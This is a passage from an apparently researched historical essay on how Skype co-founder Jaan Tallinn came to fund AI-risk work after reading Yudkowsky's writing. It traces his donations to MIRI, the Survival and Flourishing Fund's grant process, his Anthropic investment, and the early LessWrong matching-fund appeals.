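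In a lecture on 15 September 2025, Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to a recording obtained by the Washington Post. He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and his former beneficiary Yudkowsky, who was then promoting a book against building superintelligence and calling for an international treaty to halt the race towards it.

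## Jaan Tallinn: from reading to a first cheque

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of the founders of Skype, read Yudkowsky's work for months before writing to him without an introduction. They met in California in March 2009, and Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute $5,000. Among the institute's large donors, he is the clearest case of a stranger who started with the writing. Thiel had apparently met Yudkowsky at a dinner, and the Atkinses had known him from a mailing list where they could talk to him.

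### An engineer with time to spare

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia and studied physics. In 1989 he and some classmates wrote a small action game and sold it to Sweden for about $5,000. He told the website Edge in 2015 that this was a fortune at the time. After a decade in computer games he worked on Kazaa, a program for sharing files between users' computers, and then on Skype. He and the other founders sold their shares when eBay bought Skype in September 2005.

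Tallinn kept working at Skype after the sale, though less and less. In 2009 Skype's main founders were in a lawsuit with the private equity companies that had bought most of eBay's stake, and Tallinn ended up on the opposite side from Skype, which kept him from much of his daily work. He told Edge that by the time he came back half a year later, the company had moved on and he no longer fitted in easily. For several years he had money of his own and a job that took up less of his attention, and he was looking for something else important to do.

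### A program for reading Yudkowsky

The fullest account of what happened next is Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from the winter of 2018. According to the profile, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring Into the Singularity" in 2007. The essay opens with a list of turning points, from the first molecule that copied itself to the computer, with less time between each one and the next. Yudkowsky then predicts that in less than thirty years "it will end". The rest mixes computer code and quantum physics with quotations from *Calvin and Hobbes*. Tallinn wanted more, and soon discovered that Yudkowsky had written over a thousand articles and blog posts.

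Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias were awkward to read because they were mixed in with Robin Hanson's, and many had long comment threads. Tallinn wrote a program to deal with this, which he described in late April 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. The program copied Yudkowsky's posts from the web and put them in date order so that they made sense as a series. It added notes on whether Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth following, and cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply. According to Popular Science, Tallinn formatted the result for his iPhone and spent the better part of a year reading it.

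The software gave Tallinn Yudkowsky's arguments in order, but it probably made Hanson's harder to follow. Hanson (2011) recalled in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the two had debated the intelligence explosion on the blog from June to December 2008, when Tallinn was very likely reading. The program collected what Yudkowsky wrote, so Tallinn would have met Hanson's objections mainly through links or in Yudkowsky's answers. He may have read Hanson's posts separately. But anyone who reads one author for most of a year, with the comments filtered to suit them, sees less criticism than a regular reader of the same blog.

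### The email, the café and the cheque

In his email to Yudkowsky, Tallinn introduced himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype", agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity", and said he wanted to help.

Popular Science says Tallinn sent this after finishing the last of the essays, but Tallinn said on Manifold that he sent it because Yudkowsky "can write faster than I can read". Tallinn's account fits the dates better. Yudkowsky did not finish the Sequences until April 2009, a month after the two men met, so Tallinn could not have read the last essay before their meeting.

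Tallinn was already flying to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings, and he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* places the conversation at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. This is almost certainly the same meeting, since Millbrae is next to the airport. In April 2023, Tallinn said on *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had met Yudkowsky "almost exactly 14 years ago", which supports the March date.

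Tallinn had gone there to test the arguments. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had looked for flaws in them, found none, and then asked himself how he could help. Yudkowsky told Popular Science that Tallinn had "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he called very rare.

Afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000, about what his first computer game had earned. This was roughly one per cent of the institute's annual spending, and very little for someone who had sold a founder's shares in Skype. By December 2010 he was giving much more. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), he and Edwin Evans offered to match other people's gifts up to $125,000.

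### 2007, 2008 or 2009

Accounts of how Tallinn found the subject differ on the year, what he read and what finally convinced him. *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, summarises a Wall Street Journal profile of September 2026. *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, a Fortune article by Kahn (2020), also covers how he found the subject but does not mention Yudkowsky.

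| Account | When he found the writing | What he read | What convinced him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, 2015 | During the Skype lawsuit of 2009 | Yudkowsky's writings | The argument that AI will not turn out well by default |
| Popular Science, 2018 | 2007 | "Staring Into the Singularity", then over 1,000 articles and posts | The reading |
| Kahn, 2020 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Investing in DeepMind |
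| The Cognitive Revolution, 2023 | The end of his time at Skype (about 2009, according to the host) | Yudkowsky's writings | Finding no holes at the meeting |
| Semafor, 2023 | Not given | Not given | The four-hour meeting |
| Manifold, April 2026 | 2008, or possibly 2007 | Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias | "Sold" after the meeting |
| ERR, September 2026 | 2008 | Yudkowsky's work | Talking with Yudkowsky |

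The meeting in March 2009 has the firmest date, and it rules out a start in 2009 because Tallinn spent most of a year reading before it. When he spoke to Edge, he was describing how he had drifted away from Skype over several years, and he probably associated the reading with the most memorable episode of that period.

Tallinn probably began the main reading in 2008, perhaps after seeing one essay the year before. Counting back most of a year from March 2009 gives the spring or early summer of 2008, and 2008 is also the year he named first on Manifold, before wondering whether it was "even 2007". If he had started on the thousand essays in 2007, he would probably have finished well before the end of 2008 and then waited months to send his email, but according to Popular Science, the email and the meeting came soon after the reading.

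Tallinn's 2026 retelling deserves more weight than most recollections of events seventeen years old. It is a first-hand account, he admitted that he was unsure of the year, and he remembered odd details of the software that he had no reason to invent. The account is more reliable about what he read than about exactly when he read it.

Tallinn must have learned of the danger from Yudkowsky's later work, most of it on the blog, rather than from "Staring Into the Singularity". Only Popular Science mentions that essay, which it presents as a prediction that humanity would cease to exist, though there is no good reason to doubt that he read it. Yudkowsky wrote it when he still wanted the Singularity to come soon, so it could have interested Tallinn in superhuman AI but was a poor source of alarm about it. In September 2008, when Tallinn was probably partway through the blog, Yudkowsky published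 the posts in which he disowned his early plans. A reader going through the work in order of date would have seen his enthusiasm turn to fear.

Tallinn gave his $5,000 in 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, so his experience as an early investor in the company cannot have "first ignited his concerns", as Kahn wrote it had for both him and Elon Musk. On Manifold, Tallinn said he had known Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, since about 2011. He has described the investment as a result of his worries. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he put money into companies developing potentially dangerous things to have a voice in them, and that he had to walk up to Hassabis at a conference to get started. The Fortune article also calls him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for its safety research and ended up giving no money. Kahn introduced Tallinn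 through a string of comparisons with Musk, and may have mistakenly attributed some of Musk's history to him.

### The argument that persuaded him

In 2018, Tallinn said that the early argument that had persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement, the process that drives an intelligence explosion. He knew that I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965, but he had read it on Overcoming Bias, where he thought Yudkowsky had explained it very clearly.

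On Manifold, Tallinn explained why the process would speed up by comparing it to an epidemic, where more viruses cause more infections and those infections produce more viruses. If a system's ability *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, then *A* grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

How alarming this is depends on *k*, the strength of the feedback. Tallinn distinguished a slow loop from a fast one. In the slow loop, AI helps people write the software and design the chips for the next generation of AI, and every round has to wait for the chips to be manufactured. In the fast loop, a program in a data centre rewrites itself without that delay. Yudkowsky's readers in 2008 worried about the fast loop because it might leave people no time to react.

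Tallinn also told Edge that he had taken from Yudkowsky the point that the outcome is not necessarily good by default. He had evidently absorbed this from particular posts. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), which consists of notes from a phone call and the emails that followed, he cited Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" to show how a powerful machine could do terrible harm by carrying out an ambiguous request. He also argued in the emails that self-improvement was the most likely route to superintelligence, because such a program is easier to build with help from its own early versions.

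Tallinn did not say that he had compared Yudkowsky's version with Good's, so any explanation of why he found the blog so clear is partly guesswork. Length was probably one reason. Good's best-known statement of the idea takes only a few sentences, while Yudkowsky spread the argument over many posts and answered objections underneath them, and it was these answers that Tallinn's software kept.

Tallinn's work as a programmer probably also mattered. He has said that years of programming give people an intuitive sense of what a fully specified thought is like, and that he checks other people's arguments for bugs, including gaps hidden by metaphors. He told Edge that philosophers are on much firmer ground when they can point to a program as what they mean. An argument about a program that edits its own code suited him very well, and he could look for bugs in it without knowing the author's credentials.

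Programming had also taught Tallinn to expect failure. A programmer is confident that the code will work, runs it, finds a mistake, fixes it and finds another. In 2011 he objected to every form of sudden takeoff because people could neither correct its course nor reverse it. They would have to get the program right the first time, which he knew from his own work almost never happens.

He has since become less sure of this scenario. By 2018 he gave some probability to a messier future, in which AI systems reach human level without understanding their own workings well enough to improve themselves quickly. There would be no sudden intelligence explosion in a laboratory, but people would still no longer be the best planners on the planet. He admitted that he missed having one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong, and that crispness seems to have been a large part of what won him over.

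### What the reading did and what the meeting did

According to Popular Science, Tallinn became convinced by reading. Semafor reports him saying he was a sceptic until the four hours with Yudkowsky, and ERR also attributes his change of mind to their conversations. If Semafor and ERR were right, his case would look more like Thiel's, except that Tallinn had done an unusual amount of preparation.

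The email is the best evidence on this point because Tallinn wrote it before the meeting, so hindsight could not have shaped it. In it he already agreed that preparing for superhuman AI was among humanity's most important tasks, and he offered his help to a stranger. He was no longer a sceptic about the problem, though he may still have wanted to test the argument by questioning it.

Tallinn said on Manifold that after the meeting he was "sold" on the idea that "I need to do something about this". His reading had apparently already persuaded him that the danger was real and important. The meeting also let him question Yudkowsky directly, which he couldn't do by reading the posts, and judge whether to support him before giving the $5,000.

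Four hours in a café would hardly have been enough without the year of reading before it. Yudkowsky was struck by how well Tallinn already knew the details, and Tallinn could look for holes in the argument only because he had learned it thoroughly. The reading also led to the meeting, since Tallinn had no other reason to write to Yudkowsky.

Agreement alone doesn't explain why Tallinn paid, as Karnofsky's refusal to endorse the institute shows. Tallinn explained to Edge that he is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and that he looked for problems where his own contribution would matter most. He thought he could make little difference to inequality or global warming. He considered existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, a "massively underappreciated topic", and thought he could help with his reputation as well as his money.

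Tallinn gave to the institute without having studied its research closely. He told Karnofsky that he knew only a limited amount about its output and that its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem, which Tallinn had learned about mostly from a blog.

### Whether he might have come to it anyway

The first test is whether a donor read Yudkowsky's writing before meeting anyone, and Tallinn passes it more clearly than any earlier donor. His accounts mention no friend or conference that led him to Yudkowsky, whom he approached by cold email. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had counted on people coming to him through reading, as Tallinn did.

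The evidence that the reading changed Tallinn's mind is nearly as good, though it rests mostly on his word. In his earliest statement, which is also one of the plainest, he told Karnofsky in May 2011 that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He was defending a charity he supported to a man who doubted its value, so he had some reason to be generous. But he was still crediting Yudkowsky in 2026, by which time he had supported many other organisations and had no need to flatter this one.

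Tallinn's first gift, of $5,000, came soon enough after the café meeting that his reading of the blog can explain most of it. Some 21 months passed between that meeting and the matching challenge, and in that time he had got to know other people working on the risk, so the blog can explain only part of his later, larger gifts.

An award notice complicates the last test, whether another route would have been enough. In December 2012 the Lifeboat Foundation (2012), a charity concerned with dangers to humanity's survival, gave Tallinn its Guardian Award. It described him as a member of its advisory board and one of its ten largest donors, both since 2007. If those dates are right, he was already giving money to reduce existential risk before most of the year he spent reading Yudkowsky's posts, and possibly before he had read any of them. His first cheque to the Singularity Institute, in 2009,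 would then not have been his first donation to the wider cause.

The notice may be unreliable, because a charity honouring one of its own donors has no incentive to understate how long he has been with it, and Tallinn told Edge that he started engaging with the people who work on existential risk in 2009. Even if the notice is correct, it does not contradict what he told Karnofsky. He could have joined a charity with a general interest in catastrophes and still have learned about the particular danger from self-improving AI through Yudkowsky. He could also have found "Staring Into the Singularity" first and the Lifeboat Foundation afterwards, since he may have done both in 2007. The notice does suggest that he was unusually ready for the argument when he met it.

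Even without Yudkowsky's blog, Tallinn would probably have heard the argument that AI might escape human control eventually. He was a rich programmer with a physics degree and business in the Bay Area, and as a founder of Skype looking for a cause, he was an obvious person to invite to the Singularity Summit. But in 2008 he lived in Estonia, far from Thiel's parties, and few people anywhere were making that argument. DeepMind did not exist yet. He might have come to the subject some years later, through investors or AI researchers, and he would have had less reason to send his first cheque to Yudkowsky's small institute.

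## What Tallinn's money went on to support

By 2019 Tallinn had given more than $600,000 to the Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, and in April 2026 MIRI listed his contributions as $1,631,447. That is over 300 times his first cheque but a small part of his giving, which came to $51 million in 2024 alone. Much of the money went to organisations that did not exist when he met Yudkowsky, including two he helped to found.

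### Oxford, Cambridge and Boston

Some of Tallinn's early gifts went to universities, where Yudkowsky had no standing. Kahn described Tallinn as a prominent donor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and that closed in 2024. In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave it about $200,000 at the start. Two years later he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. FLI later received large gifts from Elon Musk and from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

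Tallinn had told Edge that he could help the cause with his reputation as well as his money. The Cambridge centre also drew on the reputation of Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who could raise the subject with people who would probably never have read a blog about it. FLI addressed the public more directly, publishing an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but it had little effect on the industry, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*.

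All three organisations studied dangers besides AI, as Tallinn himself did. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he ranked AI first among threats to humanity's survival, synthetic biology second, and dangers nobody has thought of yet third. He had explained his reason for putting AI first in *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 episode of the Manifold podcast. He argued that if people solved the biological risks, they would still face the risk from AI, but if they made a powerful AI safe, it could probably help with the other risks.

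Tallinn had first been alarmed by the prospect of a self-improving program, but he also paid for work on the faults of present-day AI. According to Kahn, he gave 350 ether (Ethereum's currency) in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020 to Faculty AI, a London company in which he held just under 9 per cent of the shares. The two gifts were together worth about $750,000 when he made them. Faculty used the money to hire researchers to work on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. Tallinn argued that methods for explaining a system's decisions, already useful in medicine, might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

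### A pledge tied to the price of ether

Tallinn gave Faculty coins because he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and selling it first would have left him with a capital gains tax bill and less to give. His main pledge was also tied to cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024, and from 2021 it set each year's minimum at 20,000 times the lowest price of ether that year. The minimum rose when his fortune grew, but a brief peak in the price could not raise it. In 2022, ether fell as low as $993.64, so he owed $19.9 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $23 million.

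Tallinn gave more than the minimum he had pledged every year. His first report, *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, put his grants at about twice what he had promised, and his last, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, announced the end of the pledge. He counts "endpoint grants", meaning money that has reached the organisations that will use it. The table lists his figures beside the totals for the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which he distributes much of his money. The round totals come mostly from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

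| Year | Minimum he had promised | Endpoint grants | SFF rounds, all funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $2 million | $4.3 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | $44 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | at least $10 million, to SFF | over $4 million by the end of March | $34.9 million |

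His grants over the five years total about $144 million. The last two columns only partly overlap because other people also fund some of SFF's rounds, SFF may announce a grant in one year and pay it in the next, and Tallinn also gives outside the fund. Apparently, more than half of his 2024 giving was outside the fund. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn had already mentioned a substantial project that was not included in his figures, and said that SFF's process could not handle all the money he would owe if ether held its price.

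### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

SFF distributed $2 million in its first round, at the end of 2019. Its announced totals through the 2025 round add up to about $146 million. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* gives a similar figure, crediting Tallinn with helping to direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund.

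Tallinn uses a method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation") to select grants, rather than reading all the applications and picking the winners himself. He developed it with Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the funders agree on a panel of "recommenders", who read the applications and discuss them with each other and the funders over several meetings.

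Each recommender gives every applicant a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. A recommender might think that the first $100,000 would save a small group from closing and that the next $100,000 would achieve very little. A budget is best divided when the next dollar would do equal good at every charity that receives anything. Otherwise, the recommender could do more good by moving a dollar from one charity to another.

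Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he values deferring to each. An app then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and people revise their curves as they argue. Tallinn has the final say over the amounts.

In 2025 SFF had twelve recommenders in three groups: a Main Track, a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave worse off. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* totals their recommendations, along with those of an artificial "mean" recommender that averaged everyone's curves, so a charity could do very well without a majority if one group strongly supported it. PIBBSS, a research organisation, was recommended for $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from the Freedom Track. That track recommended almost $14 million in total, while SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million,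 so Tallinn apparently found its judgement more persuasive than he had expected.

SFF gives a number of people "speculation grant" budgets to spend before a funding round has finished. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told his blog's readers that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. By the time SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, $6.15 million of the money had gone out as speculation grants.

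SFF also began offering matching pledges in 2025, fifteen years after Tallinn and Edwin Evans had done the same for the Singularity Institute. Tallinn said applicants needed to raise money more widely because SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested". About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended that year depended on other donors giving first.

In spring 2026, Liron Shapira, one of the fund's recommenders for that year, told potential applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the fund planned to give away between $20 million and $40 million that year. Shapira said Tallinn divides work against the risk of extinction from AI into two groups. Restrictive efforts would slow or limit AI, for instance through liability laws, speed limits on training and a global off switch. Constructive efforts assume that powerful AI may arrive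 anyway and try to make it go well.

### Back to LessWrong and MIRI

Some of the money went to the community where Tallinn had found the argument. LessWrong declined in the mid-2010s, and a new team revived it. That team, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. *SFF grants*, a table of the fund's awards, lists two grants to LessWrong in the first round of 2020, one of $290,000 from SFF's own account and one of $110,000 from Tallinn. Together they made up more than a fifth of the round.

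In 2025 SFF recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone and $1,607,000 for MIRI. The MIRI recommendation, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, was almost as large as the total MIRI lists under Tallinn's own name since 2009. Together the two recommendations made up 8.5 per cent of the round, so Tallinn was spending more than ten times as much on other work. The largest recommendation, just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, received $1.5 million, and the Foresight Institute, at whose dinner Thiel apparently met Yudkowsky, received $175,000.

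Tallinn relied on that circle for advice more than its share of the grants suggests. Habryka had helped to design the S-process. Lightcone also ran a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes as partly funded by Tallinn. In the second half of 2023 it organised $9.62 million in grants, and according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes. By then, the people who ran LessWrong were helping to decide where Tallinn's money went.

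In 2025 two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, held senior posts at MIRI. Only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation came from their track. The rest, which was most of the money, came from the Freedom Track, whose three recommenders included Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger long active on LessWrong. When a commenter asked Tallinn why a European spent so much in the United States, he said it had the better options but admitted to "some path-dependency". When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford, and he found his collaborators there.

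This is the strongest evidence that Tallinn's reading still affected his giving long after 2009. The blog posts led him to a small group of people, and sixteen years later he still trusted some of them to help choose his grants. The posts alone can't explain why he gave $51 million in one year.

### A thousand billionaires

Tallinn also tried to recruit others. Soon after he took up the cause, he went to see Thiel with what he called a "laundry list" of things he could do with his time and his name. Persuading other wealthy people was near the top, because none of them seemed to be paying attention. Tallinn recalled on Manifold that Thiel told him there was no point in talking to them.

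Tallinn tried anyway and concluded that Thiel had been right. By 2020 he estimated that he had talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so" and had very little to show for it. The number can hardly be exact, since Forbes counted only a little over 2,000 billionaires in the world that year. He probably meant rich people in general, over about a decade of conferences and dinners.

Tallinn failed despite his preparation. He sometimes began by asking people whether they had children and whether they could program, and he had a different pitch for each of the four combinations of answers. In a recent version he avoided the term "AI" and talked about delegation. He would say that every chief executive knows that handing over decisions gets more done but means giving up some control. Humanity is in the same position, he argued, and might hand over something it cannot do without, such as control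 of the environment it needs to survive.

Tallinn thought the difficulty was that people cannot easily fear something that has never happened, and said he had the same trouble. He named two very rich men who had taken an interest, Musk and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and said they had done so "completely independently of me".

In 2000 Yudkowsky guessed that he would need at least a thousand readers to find one person who would help. Tallinn apparently did no better with billionaires, even though he was rich himself and could meet them in person. People who don't care about the subject can stop reading a blog post without taking up the author's time, but someone making the case in person may have to spend a dinner with each of them to find out. Tallinn had spent most of a year on Yudkowsky's arguments before he offered to help, and few of the people he met probably spent more than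 an evening on them. His experience suggests that the institute's large early donors were unusual in being already inclined to listen, whether they came through an essay or a dinner.

### DeepMind, Anthropic and the race

Tallinn has also invested in companies whose work he fears. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* repeats his remark to the Estonian newspaper Äripäev that he does this so he can be present and talk to the people there. DeepMind was the first important case, and he found the position uncomfortable. On Manifold, he recalled struggling with how interesting the discussions were, even as, with his "safety hat" on, he took years off his forecast every time DeepMind invented something. He stopped being a shareholder when Google bought the company in 2014.

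Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had started the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI because they thought it was not taking safety seriously enough. Amodei and Tallinn knew each other through effective altruism, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value in that round at $623 million, while NDTV Profit cites an estimate of about $461 million. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that Tallinn had not expected to profit from it.

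He invested again in 2022, in a $580 million round that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried led. According to CzechCrunch, Forbes puts Tallinn's total investment in the AI company at about $60 million. That is more than the $45 million he gave to all his charities in the same two years.

Critics object that Tallinn, who fears a race between AI companies, has helped put another strong competitor into it. According to ERR News' *WSJ*, an English summary of the Wall Street Journal's September 2026 profile, people in AI safety disagree about whether to work at and invest in these companies or to support independent research that does not fuel the race. Tallinn partly agrees with the critics. He told the Journal that it was great to have a company so focused on safety, but that it was also proliferation, meaning the spread of a technology he considers dangerous.

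Tallinn's friends and colleagues told the Journal that he gives two reasons in reply. An investor who cared less about safety might have taken his place if he had stayed out, and he can spend his profits on charities that work to make AI safe.

The first argument works better for Anthropic's later rounds than for 2021. If Tallinn did not expect to make money, ordinary investors were probably not eager to take his place. Rzeczpospolita reports that effective altruism helped bring in a significant part of the company's early capital, so his most likely replacement was someone with similar worries, who might also have been open to the argument against investing. If Tallinn was easy to replace, his investment made the company safer only to the extent that he used his position differently from the next investor. There is little public evidence of what he achieved with that position.

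Anthropic might have raised the money without Tallinn, and its rivals would have gone on building AI without Anthropic. Whether the company has made the outcome safer depends on how much its safety work has influenced its rivals and how much its competition has sped them up, and nobody can reliably measure either. But Tallinn's investment conflicts with the aim of his giving. When he told a commenter in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* that the top priority should be to quickly slow down "the extinction race", he was a shareholder in Anthropic, one of the companies in that race.

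Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, which were meant to warn people against building a dangerous machine, also played a part in Tallinn becoming the lead investor in a company that now builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

### The share listing of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in an initial public offering that raised over $100 billion, the largest in history. CzechCrunch reports that at this price Tallinn's stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid. Forbes estimated the stake at 1.15 per cent of the company. The shares closed their first day on the Nasdaq at $97.17, which would have made his stake worth about $18.3 billion, and later fell with the rest of the market. Tallinn's exact holding is not public, and he declined to comment on it.

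Forbes put Tallinn's whole fortune at a little over $20 billion, the largest in Estonia. Two years earlier, Äripäev had estimated it at €474 million. These are paper values. Like other early shareholders, he is not allowed to sell for some months after the listing, and the share price may be very different by then.

The second argument for investing in Anthropic therefore depends mostly on the future. Shapira wrote in the spring of 2026 that some of the company's wealth was already reaching charities through Tallinn. Tallinn may have sold some shares privately before the listing, but he could also donate from his cryptocurrency, and he had based his five-year pledge on the price of ether.

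At the offer price, his stake was worth more than a hundred times everything he gave under that pledge. The $51 million he donated in 2024 was about a tenth of Äripäev's estimate of his wealth that year, and about 0.25% of Forbes's current estimate. At $51 million a year, the Anthropic shares alone would fund his giving for about 300 years. In 2025 a commenter asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving his money away in the time he thought was left before advanced AI. He said that he had no plan, that he was quite uncertain how much time was left, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

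## LessWrong readers who gave small and middling sums

Few of Yudkowsky's readers were nearly as rich as Tallinn. In LessWrong's 2013 user survey, the median age was 25 and two-fifths of respondents were students. But there were many of these readers, and from 2010 the Singularity Institute regularly asked them for money. It mostly used matching challenges, as it had done since 2004.

### How the blog raised money

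The institute maintained LessWrong and employed Yudkowsky, who had written the Sequences, the site's core reading. It also asked the site's readers for donations. Its staff and former visitors posted there, and some of them passed on its appeals.

Kaj Sotala was a visiting fellow at the institute in the spring and early summer of 2010. That December he copied its latest appeal to the site as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. He disclosed the fellowship, recommended some of the institute's new papers and suggested that readers give it money to produce more. Many replied with the amount they had just given, from £10 to $2,700. The reader who gave $2,700 described it as the whole balance of his bank account, and when others worried about him, he explained that he also had stocks, bonds and a secure job. A reader in India gave $500, more than 23,000 rupees, and said that it "really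 pinches".

Announcing a gift earned approval on LessWrong, where users award each other points called karma. One reader joked that the institute had found a way to make money from the site by "selling karma points". Another gave a little extra because of "all the great social pressure". Commenters also cited "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", a 2009 post in which Yudkowsky argued that people like his readers voice their objections in public but keep their support to themselves, as a reason to announce gifts. One thought the post was almost certainly the main reason for so many comments saying "I donated". If so, Yudkowsky's writing had taught readers to announce their donations, as well as why AI was dangerous.

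When the challenge stood at $8,500, one donor estimated that gifts announced in the comments made up about $6,700 of it, or nearly four-fifths. This is the most direct evidence that LessWrong readers were supplying the money, but it covers only the start of the challenge. Regular users of the site would have seen the appeal early, and later donors may have come from elsewhere.

After the challenge, MIRI thanked its donors by writing that "Money is indeed the unit of caring", alluding to the title of another of Yudkowsky's 2009 posts. It suggested that supporters get to know each other at local LessWrong meetups. Some donors may have been led to give by reading the blog and made personal contact only afterwards.

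### Four challenges

The first of these appeals closed on 28 February 2010. MIRI named five sponsors, Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik, who together put up $100,000 in matching funds. Evans and Joachim were already donating in 2004, before Overcoming Bias or LessWrong existed, so some of the matching money came from people who had found the institute without the blogs.

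With a few days left, the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge was $11,840 short of its goal, and *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*, a LessWrong post, asked readers to close the gap. Some who responded gave as little as $10. Discover's *Ends today. Last Chance to Contribute to 2010 Singularity Research Challenge!* passed the appeal on to readers of the blog Gene Expression, whose author thought about a third of them were sympathetic to transhumanism. The institute reached its goal on the last day, according to MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010).

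Donors could choose particular projects to support, but few wanted to. *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* records that $78,455 of the $100,000 they gave went to the general fund. When a reader later asked what had become of the promised academic papers, a researcher who had worked with the institute replied that the challenge had specifically funded only two.

Tallinn and Evans alone backed the December 2010 challenge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced Evans as a long-time donor and the chief executive of Quinly, a mobile app start-up. Tallinn was a more recent donor. Readers followed the total closely, and near the end one put it at $123,700. The challenge met its $125,000 goal in less than a month, raising $250,000 with the match, about half of what the institute spent in a year.

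In the summer of 2011 the institute offered another $125,000 in matching funds, until 31 August. This time it listed nineteen backers, including Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell, two of its large donors in 2007, and Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel. Others had clearly come from LessWrong. One backer appeared only as "Clippy", the name of a user who posed as an AI that cares only about paperclips. A reader complained that accepting Clippy's money was a conflict of interest, and another replied that he would take donations from Lucifer himself. The list also included Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Tallinn's fund later chose to help select its grants.

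Another challenge, in the winter of 2012, was for $115,000. Together, these four offered $465,000 in matching funds, and the institute ran others in the same period. Its list of backers for 2011 shows that by then some readers were helping to fund the matching offers as well as responding to them.

### What a match added

Suppose a reader gave $500 in the Tallinn-Evans challenge and Tallinn and Evans added $500, so the institute received $1,000. The match doubled the reader's gift only if Tallinn and Evans would otherwise have kept their $500.

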